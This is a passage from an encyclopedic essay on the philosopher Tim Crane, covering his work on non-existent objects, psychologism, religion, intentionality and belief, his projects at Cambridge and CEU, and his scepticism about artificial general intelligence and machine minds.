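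Crane does not offer one formula for every case. We can put "in Le Verrier's theory" in front of many claims about Vulcan, but putting "in the story" in front of claims about Sherlock Holmes does not always work. Holmes is more famous than Sir Ian Blair, head of London's police from 2005 to 2008, but Conan Doyle's stories do not mention Blair. The comparison is true because of how many people have read and thought about Holmes.

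Longworth (2014), in *The Objects of Thought, by Tim Crane*, asked why Crane can say that Pegasus is a *mythical* winged horse but deny that Pegasus is a winged horse. If Pegasus is a brindled winged horse, after all, then Pegasus is a winged horse. Crane's answer in the book is brief: "Being a mythological horse is not, of course, being a kind of horse." Longworth wanted an explanation and considered a comparison with toys, since a toy horse is not a horse either, but toys exist and so are a poor model for Pegasus.

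"Predicted", "mythical" and "postulated" are better models. A storm predicted for Friday may never happen, so nobody would infer from "it is a predicted storm" that there was a storm. Crane can therefore answer this objection. Longworth's other worry is harder to answer. If facts about Le Verrier explain every truth about Vulcan, it is not clear what we gain by saying that there are things that do not exist. Crane can reply that this is the most accurate description of what people are thinking about. But then it describes thought without explaining how we can think about things that do not exist. Jacob made the related point that Crane takes representation for granted, which a physicalist will not allow him to do.

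### Psychologism

Crane collected fifteen essays from twenty years in *Aspects of Psychologism* (2014), with a new introduction. Gottlob Frege used "psychologism" as a term of abuse for the mistake of treating the laws of logic as facts about how people happen to think. Crane defends "psychologism about the psychological" rather than about logic. On this view, mental phenomena are real and we should study them directly, using psychology and careful description of experience as well as metaphysics.

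In *Aspects of Psychologism: Précis* (2016), a summary for an Italian journal, he sets the view against that of most analytic philosophers, who have treated a belief as a relation between a person and a proposition, an abstract thing that is true or false and that different people can share. Bertrand Russell called such states "propositional attitudes". Crane thinks philosophers got this picture from language, by assuming that a belief must have the same structure as the sentence we use to report it. "Le Verrier believed that Vulcan exists", for example, has a name, a verb and a clause.

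Frege compared thinking about something to looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is like a word's *reference*, the thing the word stands for. The image inside the telescope, which anyone looking through it can share, is like the word's *sense*, the way the word presents that thing. The image on the observer's retina is like an *idea*, which belongs to one person's mind. Frege based his theory of meaning on sense and reference and left out ideas, but Crane wants the study of the mind to begin with them.

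Crane complains that even philosophers who set out to explain language through thought start from theories of language. Gareth Evans promised such an explanation in *The Varieties of Reference*, but spent the first three chapters on what Frege, Russell and Saul Kripke had said about meaning. Crane's own first paper, which used a Fregean test to tell concepts apart, is open to the same charge. He now rests his claim that perception is nonconceptual on psychologism instead.

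Crane's approach suits states that do not fit easily into a "that" clause. A person who wants a cheap burgundy wants a bottle of wine, not the truth of a proposition. Disagreement is harder for his approach to explain. If one astronomer says that Vulcan exists and another denies it, they contradict each other. Frege can explain this because, for him, one accepts the proposition that the other denies. Crane begins with what is in each astronomer's mind, so he needs another account of what they share. For non-existent objects he appeals to similarity. The Greek Hermes counts as the same god as the Roman Mercury because the stories about them are alike in relevant ways. This is harder to apply to the astronomers, because similarity comes in degrees, while two claims either contradict each other or don't.

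The essays on consciousness are mostly negative. Crane denies that the distinction between conscious and unconscious belief is meaningful, and he rejects the idea that arguments like Frank Jackson's, about what science cannot teach us, threaten physicalism. He also finds that "acquaintance", a direct awareness of things, does not help us understand consciousness.

### New Directions in the Study of the Mind

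In October 2014, Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy announced that Crane would lead New Directions in the Study of the Mind, a research project with £1.25 million from the John Templeton Foundation, an American charity. The project ran from July 2015 to July 2017. Its main question, according to the foundation's grant page, was what the philosophy and science of the mind would look like without physicalist or reductionist assumptions.

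The team's booklet, *New Directions in the Study of the Mind* (2015), distinguishes two kinds of reduction. The first identifies one thing with another, such as the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its moving molecules. The second explains one theory by another, such as the laws of heat by the statistics of molecules. A philosopher can accept one kind of reduction for the mind and reject the other. The team called the project "exploratory rather than ideological", and researchers did not have to prove physicalism false but could suspend judgement on it.

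The project set aside £700,000 of its budget for research elsewhere, in grants of £10,000 to £200,000. By March 2017 it had funded 22 projects in Britain, continental Europe, North America and Australia, on subjects that included attention in Buddhist philosophy. Fiona Macpherson at the University of Glasgow led one on augmented and virtual reality, and researchers at Macquarie University and elsewhere studied inner speech. The neuroscientist Colin Blakemore, then at the Institute of Philosophy, which Crane had founded, received £163,448.

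Crane led a weekly seminar in Cambridge, which covered consciousness in the first year and intentionality in the second. Craig French, Alex Grzankowski, Raamy Majeed and Chris Meyns made up the first team, and Laura Gow, Alexander Greenberg and Maarten Steenhagen joined later.

New Directions in the Study of the Mind also held a public lecture in May 2017, "Is the Mind a Physical Thing?", in which Crane extended his earlier criticism of physicalism. In 1990 he and Mellor had complained that nobody had said clearly what "physical" meant. In the lecture he also questioned the word "thing", arguing that physicalists and dualists still rely on seventeenth-century assumptions about what a thing is, and that their debate loses much of its point without them.

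The project held its closing conference, a three-day meeting on the human mind, in June 2017. Anil Seth spoke on consciousness and prediction, Cecilia Heyes on "cognitive gadgets" and Huda Akil on the neurobiology of mood. A physicalist could have given most of the talks. This supports Crane's claim that scientists can study the mind without first deciding whether physicalism is true, but does little to show what scientists would do differently if they gave physicalism up. An earlier conference, in May 2016, came closer to that question, with papers on non-physicalist theories of consciousness and on how a non-physical mind could have effects.

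### Editing and honours

During his Cambridge years Crane was also philosophy editor of the *Times Literary Supplement* (TLS), a London weekly that reviews books on every subject, and general editor of the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Edward Craig, one of his predecessors in the Knightbridge chair, had edited the original ten volumes in 1998, and Crane had written their entry on intentionality.

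His biographies give no years for either post. The University of Edinburgh's *Prof Tim Crane*, written after *Aspects of Psychologism* came out and while he was still at Cambridge, lists both and calls him the TLS's "philosophy consultant editor". He was still at the TLS in November 2017, after his move to CEU. CEU's current profile lists both jobs as past, so Wikipedia, which still lists him at the TLS, appears to be out of date. He also wrote for the paper, including a later article on artificial intelligence. According to the festival HowTheLightGetsIn, he has also written for the public about Jaffa Cakes, the British snack whose makers had to persuade a tax tribunal that it was a cake and not a biscuit.

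The Italian Society for Neuroethics awarded Crane its prize in 2015. In 2016–17 he was president of the Aristotelian Society, a philosophical society founded in London in 1880.

### *The Meaning of Belief*

Crane's third book of these years, *The Meaning of Belief* (2017), was his first serious attempt to write about religion. He is an atheist, but the book does not argue for atheism. In a short account of the book, Crane (2017) says he wanted to describe religion in a way that would make sense to believers.

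He thinks the "New Atheists", a group of writers that includes Richard Dawkins, failed to do this because they treated religion as a kind of primitive science. On their view, a believer holds that God made the universe much as a physicist holds that it began with a big bang, but with worse evidence. Crane agrees that most religions make claims about the universe as a whole and that these claims matter. But he denies that they are scientific, and he thinks religion contains much else.

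He describes two main elements, the religious impulse and identification. The religious impulse is the sense that there is something beyond this world that gives life a meaning even believers do not fully understand. Identification is belonging to a community whose practices connect its members with people in other places and times. The sacred links the two. When Christians take communion, for instance, the bread points to something beyond the world and joins them to everyone who has taken communion before them. Crane takes from the sociologist Émile Durkheim the idea that sacred things define a religious community.

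Crane's Cambridge colleague Arif Ahmed had already argued for a more hostile atheism in the faculty's newsletter, *Philosophy at Cambridge* (2015). Following David Hume, he argued that the testimony for miracles is much more likely to be false than true. He also asked how the promise of a life to come could reconcile anyone to death unless believers meant it literally. This is a good objection to the view that religion is only a set of practices, which Crane does not hold. Ahmed's case still poses a problem for Crane, because the claim that Jesus rose from the dead concerns an event in a particular place. Evidence bears on that claim even if it is not a scientific one, and a believer who cares whether it is true should care about the evidence.

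On the other side, Ahmed had met people who called themselves Christians but did not believe in the miracles, and religious thinkers for whom practice is central and belief incidental. They could object that Crane still gives too much weight to belief in another world. His description fits religions with a strong idea of the transcendent better than it fits these people, who have the community and its rites but may not think the rites point to anything beyond.

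Crane also disagrees with the New Atheists about what atheists should do. He doubts that the world would be better without religion, and doubts even more that arguments could get rid of it. He therefore recommends tolerance. In his view, atheists need not worry about giving offence or think that religion deserves respect, but both they and believers should try to live in peace with people they disagree with.

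## Central European University, from Budapest to Vienna (2017–2026)

CEU's philosophy department announced in May 2016 that Crane would join it, and he arrived in Budapest in August 2017. He does not seem to have given a public reason for leaving Cambridge. The announcement came almost a year before the law that would force CEU out of Hungary.

CEU began in 1991 with money from the financier George Soros. It had a charter from New York State but did all its teaching in Budapest. On 4 April 2017 the Hungarian parliament passed a law, almost overnight, requiring foreign universities to also have a campus and teach in their home country. Crane's departmental colleague Maria Kronfeldner wrote in *A University Goes into Exile*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), that the law seriously threatened only CEU. She compared working there to passing a truck on a motorcycle,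 when braking would be fatal. The university fought the law in court and also tried to comply by starting some teaching in New York.

CEU tried to comply with the Hungarian law without success, and in December 2018 it announced that it would start its American degrees in Vienna the following September. Crane wrote a letter the same day, which Leiter Reports published as *Fascists force the CEU out of Hungary* (2018). The letter was calmer than the headline. Crane explained that the Hungarian government had still not signed an agreement that its own officials had negotiated with New York State, and called this a "dismal state of affairs". He used the rest of the letter to recruit students, writing that CEU was not closing and that anyone who wanted to study philosophy there had until 31 January to apply. In October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the Hungarian law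 violated academic freedom and world trade rules, but by then CEU was already teaching in Vienna.

Crane headed the philosophy department for a time, according to the podcast site Buzzsprout, and by June 2024 he was a pro-rector, one of the rector's deputies. An undated online staff chart lists him as responsible for teaching and learning, but Central European University now gives his title as Pro-Rector for Foresight and Analysis. Academia Europaea lists the Armenson Award for Philosophy (2021) among his honours. It also lists his place, 251st out of 295, in a 2019 ranking of the philosophers cited most in the Stanford Encyclopedia.

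### Knowledge in Crisis

Crane is Director of Research of Knowledge in Crisis, a cluster of more than fifty philosophers at CEU and the universities of Vienna, Graz and Salzburg. The Austrian Science Fund is supporting it with €8,892,526 from October 2023 to September 2028, roughly five times the budget of his Cambridge project. The University of Vienna has the largest share, 49%, and CEU has 22%.

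An international jury considered 35 outline proposals in 2022 and invited 11 teams to submit full ones, according to Paris Lodron University Salzburg's *Philosophy department at the PLUS receives Cluster of Excellence award for 2023*. Five teams won funding, and the science minister announced the results in March 2023. A cluster can run for a second five-year term.

The philosophers in the cluster start from problems such as conspiracy theories about vaccines, plausible but false texts from AI systems, and widespread distrust of experts. They think specialists in the theory of knowledge cannot deal with these alone, so the cluster has six research groups, on knowledge, mind, science, ethics, society and language. Crane belongs to the knowledge and mind groups. According to Knowledge in Crisis' *Research*, the mind group asks whether there can be artificial minds, and how the mind must be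 organised if people can resist knowledge. The science group asks why many people distrust science while agreeing that scientific knowledge is important.

That last question is promising for philosophers and scientists to work on together. A theory of truth seems less likely to help address vaccine rejection, because people who reject vaccines mostly agree with everyone else about what "true" means but disagree about whom to trust.

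The cluster's output so far includes papers, public discussions and a podcast. The cluster helped fund Crane's *The Mind-Body Problem* (2025), an entry in an online encyclopedia of cognitive science. In *The AGI Question*, an episode of the Knowledge in Crisis podcast, Crane and his colleague Simon Rippon discuss whether artificial general intelligence is a scientific frontier or a marketing exercise.

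In August 2027 the cluster and the Austrian Ludwig Wittgenstein Society will hold the 48th International Wittgenstein Symposium, which Crane is organising with Lisa Doerksen and Elek Lane. The symposium takes place every year in Kirchberg am Wechsel, a village near where Wittgenstein worked as a schoolteacher, and about 200 people usually come. The speakers listed in Knowledge in Crisis' *News and Events* include Cailin O'Connor, James Ladyman and Michela Massimi.

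### "Computers don't give a damn"

Crane (2020) reviewed Brian Cantwell Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* for the TLS under the title *Computers don't give a damn*. The phrase comes from the American philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote that this was the trouble with artificial intelligence.

Crane began by conceding a good deal to proponents of AI. In the opening, available in RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn*, he recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Crane allows that Simon may have been wrong only about the date. In the same year Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, which was true then but not for long. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and its Watson program beat the best human *Jeopardy* players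 in 2011. Crane writes that many of the philosophical arguments against AI from those early decades "fell flat on their face".

Smith's own argument distinguishes the "reckoning" that computers do from "judgment", which the University of Toronto, where he taught, describes as dispassionate, deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. For Smith, a thinker with judgment cares whether its representations are true to the world. A program might find tumours on scans more reliably than a radiologist does, but the radiologist also understands that the scan is of a patient, and would be alarmed to learn that it was of a different one. The argument therefore does not depend on finding a task that computers will fail at.

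Crane was already sympathetic to this. He had written in *The Mechanical Mind* that reasoning is not just reckoning, and the review's subtitle is "The improbability of genuine thinking machines". So in his view, successes like Deep Blue's do not count as thinking.

Saying that computers cannot do something is different from saying that they do not care about it. Claims about what they cannot do have often been wrong, as Crane's own examples show, and more have proved wrong since 2020. By 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians and doing days of skilled programming on their own, so anyone who expected a lack of judgment to show up as failure at hard intellectual work was mistaken. But these results are not evidence against the claim that computers care about nothing, since a program that beats every human chess player may still not mind losing.

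Functionalists would say that depends on what minding is. They define a mental state by what causes it and what it leads to. On this view, to care about something is to keep track of it, work to protect it, give up other things for it and change one's plans when it is in danger. Anything that does all this cares, whatever its body is made of. In *The Mind-Body Problem*, Crane explains an idea of Hilary Putnam's that supports them. Different organisms probably do not share the same physical structures, but some of them very likely share mental states. An octopus can presumably be in pain, though its nervous system is very unlike ours. A functionalist will ask why a computer's circuits should be a greater obstacle.

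Crane's answer in *The Mechanical Mind*, that a computer model of a storm is not a storm, works less well for caring. A model of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, but an AI agent with access to someone's email really does send messages. Crane would do better to ask what is at stake for the machine. People care about things partly because they can be hurt, go hungry or lose their friends. An agent may work on a task for days and then drop it as soon as its user says so, and it is hard to see that anything has gone badly for the agent. A functionalist can accept all of this as a reason to think that today's computers don't care, without concluding that no computer could.

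Alex Grzankowski, who worked with Crane on New Directions in the Study of the Mind, is a critic of arguments like Crane's. With Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street, he wrote a paper criticising attempts to debunk the idea that language models have minds. He and Shevlin discuss the idea in an Audible podcast, *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, and point out that people make some of the same mistakes as chatbots. Many people, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, say two, although it was Noah's ark. So a silly mistake does not prove a lack of understanding. Even so, they think it unlikely that language models are conscious.

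### Against intelligence

Crane has spoken about AI often since then. In June 2024 Majid D. Beni interviewed him for The Brains Blog's *Tim Crane on AI and Agency*, the first in a series of short interviews, with the TLS review on its reading list. That November he gave a talk at the Technical University of Vienna. His slides, *What can philosophy tell us?* (2024), contain an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning intelligence that is not tailored to particular tasks but is more like ours. It goes roughly as follows:

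1. Engineers can train a machine to play Go or recognise faces because each task has a goal, so they can tell the machine when it has failed.
2. Without a goal there is no success or failure, and so nothing to train the machine to do.
3. Nobody in AI has any idea what the goal of general intelligence is.

Crane suspects that there is no such goal and that the question is a bad one. If he is right, AGI is not simply the next step after programs that play Go and ChatGPT.

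The second step is the weak point, because what a machine can do may be much broader than what its makers trained it to do. Crane lists ChatGPT alongside Deep Blue as a special-purpose machine. ChatGPT's makers trained it towards definite goals, such as predicting the next word of a text, but it can translate, write programs and explain a tax form. Similarly, natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring and was not a process for producing general intelligence, but people have the kind of intelligence that Crane is talking about.

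A year later, in the abstract for his Prague talk *The Myth of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he made the stronger claim that there can be no such thing as AGI, at least if the AI is computational. He says this follows from the nature of computation and the fact that "intelligence" is not a concept that a theory can use. He concludes that, in a sense, intelligence does not exist as a psychological category.

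This goes well beyond the "improbability" of 2020, though newspaper editors often write the subtitles. It also makes the conclusion less damaging to AI than it sounds. If intelligence is not a psychological category, people do not have it either, so computers are not missing something we have. We would still want to know whether computers can think or understand. Crane's lecture in Melbourne in July 2026, *Against Intelligence*, was about Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which contains the word "intelligence" only twice. That supports Crane's suspicion of the word. But Turing's question was whether machines can think, and doubts about "intelligence" do not answer it.

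In the Vienna talk Crane was also sceptical about the moral status of computers. David Chalmers had written that if AI systems become conscious, it will matter how we treat them, just as it matters how we treat fish if fish are conscious. Crane agreed that it matters which beings count morally, but asked why we should think computers ever will. The neuroscientist Christof Koch had said that a computer with the same circuitry as the brain would be conscious. Crane objected that this assumes everything the brain does is computation.

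That seems unfair to Koch, who was talking about circuitry, not programs. One can think that copying the brain's wiring would produce consciousness without thinking that running the right program on any computer would. Crane considers such questions worth discussing but not urgent, and would rather philosophers worked on the AI we have, with its unreliable answers, deepfakes and environmental harm. How urgent these questions are depends partly on how bad it would be to get the answers wrong, which he does not discuss.

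### The ant and Winston Churchill

By 2003 Crane had come to think that nobody may be able to define representation in other terms. In *On the Explanation of Intentionality* (2024), he asks why philosophers thought they had to. They usually assume that a scientifically respectable account of intentionality must explain what makes any mental state about something, without using the notion of aboutness or anything like it. They also assume that the account must work in much the same way for perception, desire and intention. Crane rejects these demands but not the hope of a naturalistic explanation, and he sketches an alternative.

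He traces the assumption to an argument of Putnam's. An ant crawling over sand happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The line is not a picture of Churchill, because looking like him is not enough. Davide Bordini, one of Crane's critics, sets out Crane's version of the argument in *Something about the Question of Aboutness* (2024):

1. No picture or word represents anything intrinsically, that is, just by being what it is.
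2. What goes for pictures and words goes for mental representations.
3. So no mental representation represents anything intrinsically.
4. So something else must connect it with what it represents.

Crane attacks the second step. We can distinguish the marks in a picture from what they depict, and then ask what connects the two. We can ask the same about a thought only if it too has something like marks. Crane sees two reasons for believing that it does. Physicalists take the marks to be events in the brain, and philosophers who model thoughts on sentences take them to be something like words. We need not accept either view, and people who already hold one of them do not need to be persuaded by Putnam's example of the ant.

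Bordini replies that Descartes and Locke were not physicalists but believed in ideas, which are in the mind and stand for things outside it. David Hume modelled ideas on pictures, not words. So a philosopher can accept the second step without holding either view that Crane mentions. Bordini adds that it is good method to treat representation as a single phenomenon until we have evidence that it isn't.

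Bordini is right about the history, and Crane's diagnosis is too narrow. His point about method is less convincing, because there is already some evidence of a difference between pictures and thoughts. A picture needs someone to take it as a picture. If a thought also needed someone to interpret it, the interpretation would be a further thought, which would need interpreting in turn, without end. Bordini could say that a thought's connection with its object is causal and needs no interpreter. But then he needs a causal theory that can explain error, and Crane thinks attempts to find one have failed.

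Even so, a naturalist should want to know how creatures with thoughts came to exist when there were once none, and Crane has yet to explain this. He grouped his replies to critics in *Explaining Intentionality* (2024) under three themes: reductionism, the metaphysics of intentionality and how to investigate it.

### Haircuts, character and belief

In *The Mind-Body Problem*, Crane treats physicalism more fairly than he and Mellor did in 1990. He presents the problem as a dilemma. If the mind is not physical, it is hard to explain how it can move the body, but if it is physical, it is hard to explain consciousness. Descartes took the mind to be a substance, meaning something that can exist independently of anything else, unlike a haircut, which cannot exist without the hair.

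He still thinks that scientists need not take sides, but notes that some theories of consciousness do start from physicalism. He also remarks that talk of "emergence", his own word for his position in 2001, has not always clarified the debate, because people use the word in several senses. Near the end he describes a way to avoid choosing between physicalism and dualism, which resembles the one in his 2017 lecture. Philosophers who drop the seventeenth-century assumptions can accept many kinds of things, but they still have to answer Papineau's argument from causal closure.

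Crane's other recent subject is belief, on which he has written with his CEU colleague Katalin Farkas. In *The Limits of the Doxastic* (2022) ("doxastic" means relating to belief), they distinguish beliefs, which govern what we do, from the conscious episodes in which we acknowledge or express them. When things go well the two agree, but they can conflict, as when a manager sincerely says that women are as able as men but only ever promotes men.

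In *Lack of Attitude* (2026), Crane and Farkas compare beliefs with character traits. We may explain a woman's behaviour by calling her generous, even if she tips well but never lends anyone a book. She need not have one stable trait that matches the word. Crane and Farkas think that "she believes that women are as able as men" works in a similar way, as a useful model of someone's unconscious dispositions that, like other models, simplifies. They criticise both the view that a belief simply is a disposition and Fodor's view that it is a representation in the mind.

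This brings Crane closer to Daniel Dennett, whom he regretted having neglected. Dennett held that something has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by ascribing beliefs to it, and he included chess computers. If belief ascriptions are useful models, it is not obvious why Crane should exclude chess computers. He can say that in our case the model describes something mental, the unconscious dispositions, which a computer lacks. But then he has to explain what makes an unconscious disposition mental. According to Central European University, he is now working on the nature of the unconscious.
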